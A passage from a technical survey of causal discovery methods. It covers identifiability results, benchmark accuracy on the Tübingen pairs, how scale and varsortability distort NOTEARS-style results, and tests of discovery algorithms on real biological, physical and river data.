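(∂²π/∂x²) / (∂²π/∂x∂y) = −1/g′(y)

so the left-hand side must not depend on x. When the data come from a model in which X causes Y, it does depend on x unless f, the noise and the distribution of X fit together in a special way. If the noise is normal, the only exception is a straight line with a normally distributed X. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, cite a proof that all the exceptions fall into five classes. There are none if f takes the same value at two different points, as X² does.

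In practice, a program fits a curve in each direction, measures how strongly the residuals depend on the supposed cause, and chooses the direction with less dependence. Mooij and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure finds the right direction with unlimited data if an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction, a condition the program does not check.

Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen's post-nonlinear model also allows for a distortion of the result, for example by a measuring instrument:

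Y := φ(f(X) + E)

where φ is an invertible function. *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (Zhang, 2012) shows that the direction is identifiable in most cases and lists all the exceptions. One exception is Y := e^(X+E), where X and E are normal with equal variances. The logarithm of Y is then a linear function of X with normal noise, so the model fits both ways. An additive noise model does worse on the same data. It does not fit X → Y, because the noise multiplies e^X, but it fits Y → X perfectly, because X is half the logarithm of Y plus independent noise. More data would only make the program more confident of the wrong answer.

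Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, prove that even in a linear model with normal noise, the whole graph, including the direction of each arrow, is identifiable if every noise term has the same variance and every variable is observed. For example, if X := N_X and Y := X + N_Y, and both noise terms have variance 1, then Y has variance 2. The reverse model would need noise with variance 2 for Y and 1/2 for X, which breaks the equal-variance assumption. Measuring Y in different units would also break it.

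Later work weakens these conditions. *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019) extends the result to some cases where the variances are unequal. Peña (2018), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Dependent Errors Having Equal Variances*, allows some dependence between the noise terms, but says researchers should judge in each domain whether equal variances are plausible. Repeated readings from one instrument might have equal error variances, but there is little reason to expect this of a person's income and blood pressure.

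### The Tübingen cause-effect pairs

To test such methods on real data, Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. Background knowledge shows which variable in each pair is the cause. For instance, a weather station's altitude affects its average temperature, not the reverse. The methods receive only the numbers, without the variable names, from which a language model could recognise the answer.

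Several pairs may come from one data set, such as the age of a shellfish paired with four different measures of its weight. Mooij and colleagues therefore counted each data set equally, however many pairs it supplied. They left out five pairs in which a variable consisted of more than one number.

The original additive noise method chose the right direction for 63% (± 10 percentage points) of the weighted pairs. This is weak evidence of skill, because guessing on 37 independent pairs would typically give an accuracy between about 42% and 58%. Another version reached 69%, but the difference was not significant. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, and calculated that after correcting for the number of methods, they would need about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65% to be significant.

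They also measured how well each method's confidence scores separated the two directions, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The original method scored 0.74 ± 0.05. It also did reasonably well on simulated data in which the noise was not additive, so it can still work when its assumption is moderately violated.

Information-geometric causal inference, a rival family of methods designed for relations with almost no noise, looked much less reliable. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of around 80%, but it did less well on the larger benchmark. For two of its versions, adding noise with a standard deviation of one billionth to the standardised data reduced the accuracy to chance, though no real causal relation could depend on so small a change. Mooij and colleagues attribute part of the problem to rounding in the recorded values.

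Another approach is to let the program leave some pairs undecided. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) does this with a statistical test on 98 of the pairs. It was right about 70% of the time on the pairs it decided.

### Comparing flexible models

*Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2023) compares the two causal directions by marginal likelihood, which averages the fit over all the mechanisms that the prior allows. The best fit may be equally good in both directions, because the models do not rule out any form of mechanism completely and can fit a very wide range of joint distributions either way.

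This can favour one direction because, under the prior, the mechanism is independent of the distribution of the cause. Knowing how common each value of X is should give no information about how X produces Y. If we model the same data with the effect as the cause, the two parts usually have to match. In the first example, Y has density (2 − |y|)/4, and given Y = y, X is uniform over a range of width 2 − |y|. If Y really caused X, the width of that range would have to be exactly four times the density of Y at every point. Such a match is very improbable when the two are drawn independently from the prior.

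Dhir and colleagues prove that two equally flexible models can tie on every dataset only if this independence holds in both directions. The BDe score's prior meets this condition, which makes its ties possible. The uniform prior tried on the vitamin survey does not, but the asymmetry there was too small to be useful.

This approach cannot promise the right answer even with unlimited data, but it comes with an estimate of how often it will be wrong. If the two directions are equally probable beforehand and the models are correct, the probability of error is

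P(error) = ½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of datasets that the two models predict. It is 0 if they predict exactly the same datasets equally often, and 1 if they never predict the same one. Suppose only three datasets are possible. X → Y gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Y → X gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then TV is 0.6 and the probability of error is 20%. Choosing X → Y on the first dataset and Y → X on the third, and tossing a coin on the second, does indeed fail one time in five.

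For their own model, Dhir and colleagues estimated this probability by generating 100 datasets of 1,000 records each. It was approximately zero. They then compared the model with earlier methods, mostly using published scores for the latter. The table gives AUCs as percentages, so that 50 means guessing:

| Method | Simulated pairs with additive noise | Tübingen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 72.2 | 31.1 |
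| Additive noise | 90.7 | 63.9 |
| Post-nonlinear | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| CGNN, which uses neural networks | 89.3 | 76.6 |
| Dhir and colleagues | 89.3 | 78.3 |

The additive noise method did best where its assumption held, but fell well behind on the real pairs. LiNGAM did worse than guessing there, and Dhir and colleagues point out that few of the relations are linear. Their own method beats CGNN by only a small margin. The additive noise method scores 10 points lower here than in Mooij and colleagues' tests, so how researchers run the comparison can affect the scores more than which of the best methods they use. *Causal Inference via Kernel Deviance Measures* (2018) also claims a clear improvement on earlier methods, after combining several settings of its own method by majority vote.

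An AUC of 78.3 means that, given one random pair of each direction, the method ranks them wrongly about 22% of the time. The model's estimated error rate was near zero. Dhir and colleagues prove that the true and estimated error rates must be close if the model's datasets resemble real ones, but nobody can measure that resemblance directly. A Scientist AI that treated such a model's probabilities as accurate would probably be overconfident.

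Later work tries to extend the idea. Because marginal likelihoods are hard to compute for neural networks, *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) trains a network to produce a posterior over whole graphs. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) models each direction with Bayesian neural networks and picks the direction that compresses the data more, since a higher marginal likelihood means a shorter code.

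The Scientist AI's prior favours theories with short descriptions, and this preference could supply some evidence about causal direction without any explicit rule about noise. According to Mooij and colleagues, if the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism, then describing the two separately takes no more bits than separately describing the distribution of the effect and the mechanism from effect to cause. The number of bits here is the length of the shortest possible program, which nobody can compute in general.

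### Whether real mechanisms obey the restrictions

There is no general reason to expect noise to be additive or effects to be linear. Noise that is the sum of many small influences also tends towards a normal distribution, which weakens the non-normality LiNGAM relies on. The independence of cause and mechanism is a more plausible assumption, because chance alone would rarely violate it. But as with exact cancellation, some systems are designed in ways that do. A doctor who knows how a drug works may choose doses to suit its effects, so the distribution of doses will contain information about the mechanism.

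Hidden causes are a more common problem. In the barometer and storm example, the hidden cause is air pressure, which a good barometer tracks closely. The strength of the storm is therefore nearly a function of the reading plus independent noise, so a program that must choose between two arrows will probably report that the barometer causes the storm. Measurement error can also produce the wrong arrow. If Y follows X almost exactly but we record X with a faulty instrument, the recorded X looks like Y plus independent noise, and the program will reverse the arrow.

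With true-or-false variables, the form of the mechanism gives much less evidence about which variable is the cause. In an additive noise model for two binary variables, the noise flips the outcome equally often whatever the value of the cause, so P(Y=1 | X=0) and P(Y=1 | X=1) must add up to 1. In the vitamin survey they add up to 0.80, and the corresponding probabilities for Y → X add up to about 1.09, so the model fits neither direction. The Scientist AI's variables are all true-or-false, so these methods could help it only where many statements together describe a quantity, such as "the temperature was above 10°C", "above 11°C" and so on.

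Researchers can often detect that a restriction has failed. If the residuals depend on the supposed cause in both directions, neither additive noise model is right, and the program should not choose the better-fitting one. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) uses tests of this kind to sort 99 of the Tübingen pairs into three groups: those for which a linear model without confounding is tenable, those for which it becomes tenable after adding one hidden confounder, and those that may need nonlinear methods.

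Passing such a test does not prove that the restriction holds. Shimizu and colleagues accept that observational data can never fully confirm a causal model, but they expected trouble only from cases built by "mischievous data designers". The barometer shows that trouble can also arise in an ordinary case, although a large enough sample would reveal the instrument's small errors. The surest check is to compare the predicted directions with experimental results. With enough pairs whose direction is known from experiments, one could also measure how often a method is right when it gives a direction 90% probability, and correct its probabilities. The 37 data sets behind the Tübingen pairs are too few for that.

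## Causal discovery by continuous optimization and the effect of measurement scale

Few real datasets come with a known causal graph, so researchers mostly test discovery methods on simulated data. From 2018, a new family of methods based on continuous optimization did very well on these tests. But much of the simulated causal graph could be inferred from the scale of the variables, and changing their units could reverse the arrows that the methods found.

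### Turning the search into a smooth problem

Older score-based methods usually change a graph one arrow at a time. NOTEARS, the method in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018), instead searches over matrices. It describes a linear model of d variables by a matrix W, whose entry w_ij is the coefficient of X_i in the equation for X_j. A zero entry means there is no arrow from X_i to X_j. Because coefficients can change gradually, a program can adjust all of them at once by following the slope of a score, much as in training a neural network.

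The score is the total squared error. For each variable, the program averages the squared difference between the recorded value and the value that the equation predicts, and then adds up these averages. It can also add a penalty that favours fewer arrows. With no other restriction, the best matrix would use every variable to predict every other one, which creates cycles. NOTEARS therefore requires

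h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

where W∘W is W with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, and tr (the trace) adds up the diagonal entries.

To see why this rules out cycles, write A for W∘W. The entry of A^k in row i and column j adds up all the routes of k steps from X_i to X_j, each weighted by the product of its squared coefficients. The diagonal entries therefore cover the routes that return to their starting point. The exponential combines routes of every length:

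exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The identity matrix I has trace d, so subtracting d leaves the total weight of the closed routes. Squaring the coefficients prevents positive and negative routes from cancelling, so the total is zero only if the graph has no cycles. For two variables with coefficients a and b in opposite directions,

h = (ab)² + (ab)⁴/12 + …

This is about 1.09 if both coefficients are 1, about 0.01 if one falls to 0.1, and 0 if one is 0.

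The program approaches the requirement in rounds. In each round it minimises

F(W) + (ρ/2) h(W)² + α h(W)

where F is the score and ρ sets the strength of the penalty on cycles. It then raises α by ρh(W), which makes any remaining cycles more costly in the next round. Fewer than ten rounds are usually enough. Finally, it deletes all coefficients below a fixed size, including tiny ones left over from cycles.

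This procedure can stop at a matrix that no small change would improve, even if a very different matrix would score better. However, Zheng and colleagues found that its results on simulated graphs of ten variables were often close to the best possible. In tests with up to 100 variables, NOTEARS recovered dense graphs much better than a leading greedy search, and it did well with both normal and non-normal noise.

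### What the successors changed

GOLEM, which Ignavier Ng, AmirEmad Ghassami and Kun Zhang introduced in 2020, replaces the strict ban on cycles with a penalty and the squared error with a likelihood for normal noise. It comes in two versions. If E_j is the squared error for variable j, the main part of each score is:

GOLEM-EV: (d/2) log(E_1 + … + E_d)

GOLEM-NV: ½(log E_1 + … + log E_d)

The first score assumes that all the noise terms have equal variances, and the second allows them to differ. Both include the term −log|det(I − W)|, which is zero for any graph without cycles.

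DAGMA, by Bello and colleagues, changes the test for cycles. The simplest form of the new test is −log det(I − W∘W), which divides the weight of closed routes of length k by k instead of k!, so long cycles count for much more. In a ring of ten variables with small coefficients, the new measure is about 9!, or 362,880, times as large as the old one. The slope that pushes the program away from such a cycle is therefore less likely to nearly vanish. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, report that this change noticeably improves results under equal noise variances but not under unequal ones.

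### How a change of units reverses an arrow

Let X be normal with variance 1, and let Y := X + N, where N is independent normal noise with variance 1. The total squared error for X → Y is the variance of X, which has no cause in that graph, plus the variance of Y that X leaves unexplained. For Y → X it is the reverse:

| Data | Error for X → Y | Error for Y → X | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | X → Y |
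| Both variables standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Tie |
| Y divided by 10 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 | Y → X |

Standardising means rescaling each variable to have variance 1. Dividing Y by 10 could be just a change of units, such as recording a length in centimetres instead of millimetres, yet it makes the method return the wrong causal direction, and more data would not correct the error.

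With two variables, the method only compares their variances. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the error for X → Y minus the error for Y → X is

r²(Var(X) − Var(Y))

so the arrow always runs from the variable with less variance to the one with more. The original units give the right answer because the noise variances are equal, as Peters and Bühlmann's result requires. The GOLEM-NV score does not depend on the units here. It ties in all three rows, because the two errors always have the same product.

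Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, give an example with four variables, uniform noise and 1,000 records. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data but reversed an arrow after the data were standardised, while LiNGAM found the right graph both times. They also multiplied one variable by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in turn, and in NOTEARS's output it changed from a cause of the others into an effect of them. A variable with a large variance contributes most to the total error, so NOTEARS can reduce that error most by drawing arrows into it.

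They conclude that NOTEARS and methods with similar scores are unsuitable for finding true causes in real data. They acknowledge that Zheng and colleagues had not claimed that the graphs NOTEARS produces are causal, though later papers often treated them as such.

### Simulations that give away the causal order

The same weakness can look like a strength in a simulation. Each simulated variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, measure this tendency with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that end at a variable with more variance than the one where they start. A tie counts as half. If the variables in a chain X → Y → Z have variances 1, 3 and 2, variance rises from X to Y and from X to Z but not from Y to Z, so varsortability is 2/3.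 A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that the variances carry no useful information about it.

Simulations commonly draw coefficients at random with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of these values are above 1, which is enough to give the effect more variance than its cause if nothing else connects the two. If the cause has no causes of its own, the chance that the effect has more variance exceeds 93%. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in the linear simulations that Reisach and colleagues ran and above 0.71 in the nonlinear simulations they examined.

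They wrote a deliberately simple program called sortnregress to test how much this cue helped. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all those before it, using a method that sets weak coefficients to zero. On graphs of up to 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. Standardising the data lowered varsortability to exactly 0.5, so sortnregress could only order the variables at random. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV, which had performed excellently before, did far worse. GOLEM-NV improved somewhat when it started from an empty graph, but still did not recover the true graph.

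On standardised data, the continuous methods failed to recover even the Markov equivalence class, which the data identify in these simulations, so their errors went beyond arrows whose direction the data cannot determine. Sorting by variance also helped in nonlinear simulations. On one set of sparse graphs, it got the effect of an intervention wrong for about 8 pairs of variables, compared with 28 for a random order.

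Real variables need not follow this pattern, even when they share a unit. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. The player's distance may vary by metres and the dart's by centimetres.

### Cues that survive standardising

Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations between variables unchanged, and these can also reveal the causal order. Consider a chain in which each coefficient is 2 and each noise term has variance 1:

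X := N_X

Y := 2X + N_Y

Z := 2Y + N_Z

The variances are 1, 5 and 21. The noise supplies 1/5 of the variance of Y but only 1/21 of the variance of Z, so the correlation rises from 0.89 between X and Y to 0.98 between Y and Z. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald used this pattern to guess the direction of simulated chains, with 4,000 chains for each length:

| Variables in the chain | Sorting by variance, original data | Sorting by variance, standardised | Comparing correlations, standardised |
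|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% correct | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 50.2% | 86.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 50.0% | 97.0% |

The two directions of a chain are Markov equivalent, so the high scores must come from the way the simulation draws its coefficients and noise.

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, extend the idea to other graphs. They regress each variable on all the others and calculate R², the share of its variance that the regression explains. R² does not depend on units, and in simulated data it tends to rise from cause to effect. "R²-sortability" is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of variance. In the chain above, R² is 0.80 for X, 0.96 for Y and 0.95 for Z. Y has the highest R² because it has a neighbour on each side to predict it, so R²-sortability is only 2/3.

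Their program R²-SortnRegress sorts the variables by R² and then regresses as before. They tested it on standardised data from graphs with 20 variables and 40 arrows. On scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have very many connections, it beat PC and a greedy search called FGES except where R²-sortability was lowest. On more evenly connected graphs, it was competitive with them only when R²-sortability was close to 1.

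They also show that if the logarithm of the coefficients' size is positive on average, R² approaches 1 as a chain gets longer. The usual range of 0.5 to 2 meets this condition, since the logarithm averages about 0.16. Standardising such data afterwards leaves variables that are almost exact copies of their causes. If the chain above continued to a tenth variable, that variable's own noise would supply only about three millionths of its variance.

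*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes standardising each variable during the simulation, before its effects are calculated. In the chain above, Y would be rescaled to variance 1 before it entered the equation for Z. Noise would then make up 1/5 of the variance of both Y and Z, and both correlations would be 0.89. R² would be 0.80 at each end and 0.89 in the middle, so these values would not show which end of the chain came first.

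This does not remove every pattern. Suppose two independent causes, each with variance 1, have coefficients of 1 on a shared effect whose noise also has variance 1. Then R² is 0.67 for the effect and 0.50 for each cause, whatever the units. But this kind of collider can be identified from independences anyway.

### Other explanations for the failure

Ng, Huang and Zhang dispute that varsortability explains the success and failure of these methods. Ng and Zhang are two of GOLEM's three designers. In one of their counterexamples, A causes B with coefficient 1/2, A causes C with coefficient 1, and B causes C with coefficient 1/2. The noise variances are 1/2, 1 and 1/2. The variances of A, B and C are 0.50, 1.13 and 1.53, so varsortability is 1. But the true graph has a total squared error of 2.00, and the graph with the arrow between B and C reversed has an error of 1.92. NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and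 an exhaustive search all chose the wrong graph. Ng and colleagues prove that such cases are not confined to a few exact settings of the parameters, and that the true graph can have the lowest error even when varsortability is low.

For methods that assume equal noise variances, they blame the "noise ratio", the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. Standardising changes the noise variances, and in the two-variable example it raises the ratio from 1 to 2. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and many arrows, it raised the ratio from 1 to about 2,000, far outside the range in which least squares is guaranteed to find the true graph.

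GOLEM-NV allows unequal variances, so this explanation does not apply to it directly. Ng and colleagues tested it on sparse graphs with 50 variables, a million records and varsortability of 0.97. Starting from an empty graph, it ended about 120 edge changes away from the correct equivalence class. PC and FGES were fewer than two changes away, and the empty graph itself was 50 away. When GOLEM-NV started from the FGES result instead, it did well with or without standardising. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be getting stuck at poor solutions. Using the same score in NOTEARS and DAGMA did not help, and both were still more than 70 changes away with a million records.

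These results show that varsortability is not a complete explanation, but the equal-variance methods are still no safer to use, because they need data in units that make the noise variances nearly equal. A researcher who does not know the graph usually cannot find such units. The two explanations also overlap in the usual simulations, where similar noise variances and large coefficients make variance grow from cause to effect.

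### What a fair test looks like

Researchers have often standardised simulated data since 2021, and Reisach and colleagues cite seven papers published by 2023 that do so. Reisach and colleagues consider standardisation only a superficial fix. They recommend that benchmarks also report R²-sortability and the score of R²-SortnRegress, and have released software for both. The older methods are still used for comparison, and NOTEARS and DAGMA appear in *Mapping and Advancing the Scalability-Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (2026).

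A fair test would run each method on the same data in several sets of units and compare it with the two sorting programs and a random order. If a method does no better than sorting, its score is weak evidence that it can find causes outside the simulation. The test should also vary the noise variances and the typical size of the coefficients, since a method may work only for the values its designers had in mind.

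The cut-off for deleting weak arrows needs the same care. Ng and colleagues point out that many papers used a cut-off of 0.3 on simulations whose true coefficients were all at least 0.5 in size. This gave the new methods an advantage they would not have on real data. When the true coefficients were smaller, the same cut-off deleted real arrows even with a million records.

Scoring should also reflect what can be inferred from the data. In a linear model whose normal noise terms have unknown, unequal variances, a method that reliably orients more arrows than the equivalence class determines must be using some other regularity in the simulation. Evaluators should check whether real data have the same regularity.

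The same problem could affect networks such as Do-PFN, which learn from simulated SCMs. If variance or R² usually rises from cause to effect in those simulations, a well-trained network should learn to use that pattern. Its answers would then be right on average for new simulations, but could be wrong with high confidence for real variables that do not follow the pattern.

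## How discovery algorithms have done on real scientific data

In *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), Brouillard, Squires and colleagues complain that current methods often rely on unrealistic assumptions and that researchers test them only on simulated toy datasets, often with inadequate measures of success. Researchers who have tested algorithms on real data have taken the right answer from the biological literature, from experiments whose results they hid from the algorithm, or from physical systems whose layout they knew.

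### Signals inside immune cells

Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known test on real data, reported in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*. They studied how molecules pass signals inside human T cells, a type of immune cell. They measured the levels of 11 molecules in thousands of individual cells under nine conditions. Some conditions stimulated the whole cell, and others activated or blocked a particular molecule. A program then searched for high-scoring causal graphs, and the team kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of the best 500.

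This left 17 arrows. Fifteen matched links that biologists considered well established, although one of the fifteen pointed the wrong way. The other two each had some support in an earlier paper. The program missed three well-established links. Eleven variables allow 110 possible arrows, and 18 of these were well established, so 17 arrows drawn at random would match about three. Joining every pair of correlated molecules would not have worked either, because most pairs were correlated.

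Much of this success depended on the interventions. When Sachs and colleagues ran the program on 1,200 cells without interventions, it found only ten links and could not determine the direction of any of them. Eight of the ten had support in the literature, and the program missed ten others. The full dataset had 5,400 cells, so the smaller sample may also explain some of the missing links. The interventions also helped determine the direction of links between molecules that nobody had manipulated. The program correctly drew an arrow from a protein called Raf to one called Mek, although no condition targeted Raf, because the opposite direction would have fitted badly with the rest of the graph.

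Many later papers have used these data as a benchmark, but the reference graph is less certain than that use suggests. Some researchers score their methods against a version with 17 arrows, others against one with 20. The accepted network summarises studies of many kinds of mammalian cell, and Sachs and colleagues warned that it does not represent all of them. Their support for the two less familiar arrows came from rat heart cells and colon cancer cells. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* later showed that blocking a molecule can have different effects in different biological contexts. An arrow that is right for another cell type may therefore be wrong for T cells.

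Signalling networks also contain feedback, which a graph without cycles cannot represent. Sachs and colleagues think this is the most likely reason for the three missing links. A method that assumes no feedback could therefore score lower because of an error its assumptions made unavoidable.

### Predicting the effects of deleting a gene

Researchers can test a discovery algorithm without a reference graph by checking its predictions of which interventions will have large effects. Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010) did this for yeast in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*. Their method, IDA, uses the PC algorithm to find a Markov equivalence class and calculates the effect of one gene on another in every graph in the class. It then reports the smallest absolute effect. If one graph implies an effect of 0.8 and another implies none, IDA reports zero.

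IDA received the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures. The team then compared its predictions with experiments in which biologists had deleted 234 of the genes, one at a time. They counted a prediction as correct if the effect was among the largest 10% of the 1.25 million effects in those experiments. Lasso and elastic net, the two methods used for comparison, are forms of regression designed for data with many variables:

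| Method | Correct among its top 50 predictions |
|---|---|
| IDA | 33 |
| Lasso | 10 |
| Elastic net | 8 |
| Random guessing | 5 on average |

This is strong evidence that observational data can help identify large causal effects, even with far more variables than records. It is weaker evidence that IDA recovers the graph, since the test covers only its most confident predictions. Deleting one gene can also affect many others, so if several of the 33 successes came from the same deletion, the total is weaker evidence than 33 independent successes would be.

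The team also tried IDA on simulated ten-gene networks from the DREAM4 competition. In one set of five networks, 16 of IDA's top 50 predictions were right, compared with 6 for elastic net, 5 for Lasso and about 5 expected from guessing.

The next competition in the series, DREAM5, compared more than 30 methods on gene activity data from yeast and two species of bacteria, and on simulated data. Daniel Marbach and colleagues reported in 2012 that no method was best on every dataset, and that pooling the methods' predictions worked better than relying on a single method. For the bacterium *E. coli*, the pooled network had about 1,700 links, and they estimated that about half were right. These results are only indirect evidence about causal discovery, because many of the methods only rank links by correlation or regression, and because the organisers told participants which genes could act as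 regulators, which settled the direction of most links in advance.

### Hundreds of experiments on single cells

Biologists can now suppress hundreds of genes, one at a time, and measure the results in individual cells. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such datasets, one from the human cell line K562 and one from the human cell line RPE1. Each has about 163,000 cells, including about 11,000 with no gene suppressed. The K562 dataset covers experiments on 622 genes, and the RPE1 dataset covers 383.

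Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the benchmark evaluates each method in two ways. It compares the method's arrows with databases of interactions that biologists have reported, and it tests the graph on a fifth of the cells, which the method never sees. The test on unseen cells gives two scores. If a method draws an arrow from gene A to gene B, suppressing A should change the activity of B, and the first score is the average size of such changes. The second is how often suppressing one gene changes another when the graph has no path from the suppressed gene to the other. A method that draws only a few strong arrows will do well on the first score and badly on the second.

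In this first round, methods that use the experiments did not do better than methods that use only the untouched cells, although in theory they should. GIES, which extends a greedy search called GES to use interventions, ranked below GES on both datasets. GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from all the others and does not model causes, ranked first on K562. Sortnregress, the deliberately simple program that sorts variables by variance, ranked first on RPE1. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that variance carries some information about causal order in these real data too, and that most of the other methods fail to use it.

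The organisers then held a public contest, described in *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023), that required entries to use the data from interventions. The best entries did much better than the earlier methods. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) reports that two entries, Guanlab and Mean Difference, stood out on both kinds of evaluation. These two and two other entries also improved substantially when given experiments on more genes, while the older methods gained little or got worse.

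Interventional data can therefore help, but the success of Mean Difference gives only limited support to causal discovery. The method makes almost no use of a graph. For cells with gene A suppressed, it compares the average activity of every other gene with that gene's average in untouched cells. The experimental score measures nearly the same thing, so a high score is unsurprising, although Mean Difference also did well against the databases. The method cannot distinguish a direct effect of A on B from an effect through a third gene.

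Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, found a similar result with melanoma cells. Mean Difference usually scored highest, and several causal methods scored close to a random baseline. On the full set of 221 genes, the graphs from any two methods shared at most 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either, so at most one of the graphs could be close to the truth.

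### Systems with a known structure

The builder of a machine can know which parts affect which. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) presents two devices built for testing algorithms. In one, fans push air through a tunnel, and in the other, light passes through rotating polarising filters. A computer can set some variables and measure others, so it can quickly produce large datasets with or without interventions. Gamella and colleagues supply a causal model of each device, which they have checked by experiment, and demonstrate uses of the devices that include causal discovery.

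A simple mechanism can still be hard to discover. When polarised light meets two filters in turn, the second lets through a share of the light that depends on the angle between them:

share = cos²(θ₁ − θ₂)

Suppose someone sets each filter to a random angle, chosen independently and evenly around the circle. The amount of light that gets through depends on the difference between the two angles, but it is statistically independent of either angle alone, because every difference is equally likely whatever that angle is. The PC algorithm would find these independences and delete the arrows from both angles to the light, and more data would not correct the mistake. The independences violate faithfulness without any fine-tuned coefficients. Turning one filter while holding the other still would reveal the effect.

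Rivers are a system outside the laboratory whose causal structure is known, since water at one measuring station can affect the flow downstream but not upstream. *CausalRivers* (2025) uses this structure to test discovery methods on flow records from more than 1,000 stations in Germany. Many well-established methods did poorly, and simple baselines occasionally matched them. Rain is an obvious hidden confounder in the data, because the same rain can raise two rivers that never meet. The data also allow a shortcut like the one in simulations. Tributaries add water, so a program could guess many causal directions correctly by sorting the stations by average flow.

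In climate science, established physics can sometimes be used to check an algorithm's results. In 2019, Jakob Runge and colleagues applied PCMCI, a method that adapts independence tests to time series, to monthly records from the eastern, central and western tropical Pacific. Pairwise comparisons linked all three regions directly, but PCMCI found that the east affects the west through the centre, which agrees with the known path of the trade winds. However, this example has only three variables, and the researchers knew the answer beforehand.

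### Predictions that later experiments confirmed

A stricter test is to run an experiment after the algorithm has predicted its result. Sachs and colleagues did this for one of their less familiar arrows, from a protein called Erk to one called Akt. Their graph implied that blocking Erk would change Akt but not a third protein, PKA, even though PKA was correlated with Erk. When they suppressed one form of Erk in T cells, Akt activity fell and PKA activity did not change detectably. Suppressing the other form did not affect Akt. The graph had correctly distinguished an effect of Erk from a correlation, but the link from Erk to Akt was new only for this kind of cell.

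Stekhoven, Moraes and colleagues (2012), in *Causal stability ranking*, looked for genes that control when a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, flowers. They had only 47 records, each covering 21,326 genes. Their method runs IDA on 100 random halves of the data and favours genes that consistently rank highly. Its top 25 included five genes already known to affect flowering. Three of these came from a standard list of 119, and 25 genes chosen at random would include an average of 0.14 from that list.

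The team then ordered mutant seeds for 13 of the other genes and got enough healthy plants to test nine. Four of the nine mutants differed from the control plants in at least one measure of flowering time, at the usual 5% level. The team ran 21 tests on the nine mutants, and six were positive, compared with about one expected by chance. However, the lowest p-value was 0.02, and none of the results would be significant after a standard correction for running 21 tests. The team also did not test mutants of randomly chosen genes, which would have shown how often deleting a random gene changes flowering time. Some of the five mutants that showed no difference may be false negatives, because a plant may have a spare copy of the deleted gene.

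Five predictions from these two studies were confirmed, one about a link between proteins and four about genes. DREAM5 adds more if we count methods that do not look for causal graphs. Marbach and colleagues tested 53 new links from the pooled *E. coli* network, and the experiments supported 23 of them. The yeast and single-cell benchmarks add none, because they used experiments that had already been done.

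Stekhoven and colleagues recommend their method for deciding which experiments to run first, but say it cannot confirm a cause because its assumptions cannot be checked. A success rate of four in nine could be good enough for a system that proposes experiments. A guardrail that has to judge an action immediately would need a much higher rate, or at least an accurate estimate of how often it is wrong.

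### Why the results are often weak

An algorithm can fail because its assumptions are false or because it has too little data. It can also appear to fail because the reference graph is wrong. All three problems occur in biology, but some of the tests can distinguish between them.

The strongest evidence is for violated assumptions. Sprengel and Velten simulated gene networks whose true graphs they knew, so errors in a reference graph could not affect the scores. With ten genes and no measurement noise, two causal methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mean Difference scored 0.80 and GRNBoost2 scored 0.53. They then added noise that imitated how real instruments count molecules and miss some of them. AVICI and DCDI became much less accurate, while the scores of Mean Difference and GRNBoost2 hardly changed. With 40 genes and this noise, Mean Difference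 scored highest.

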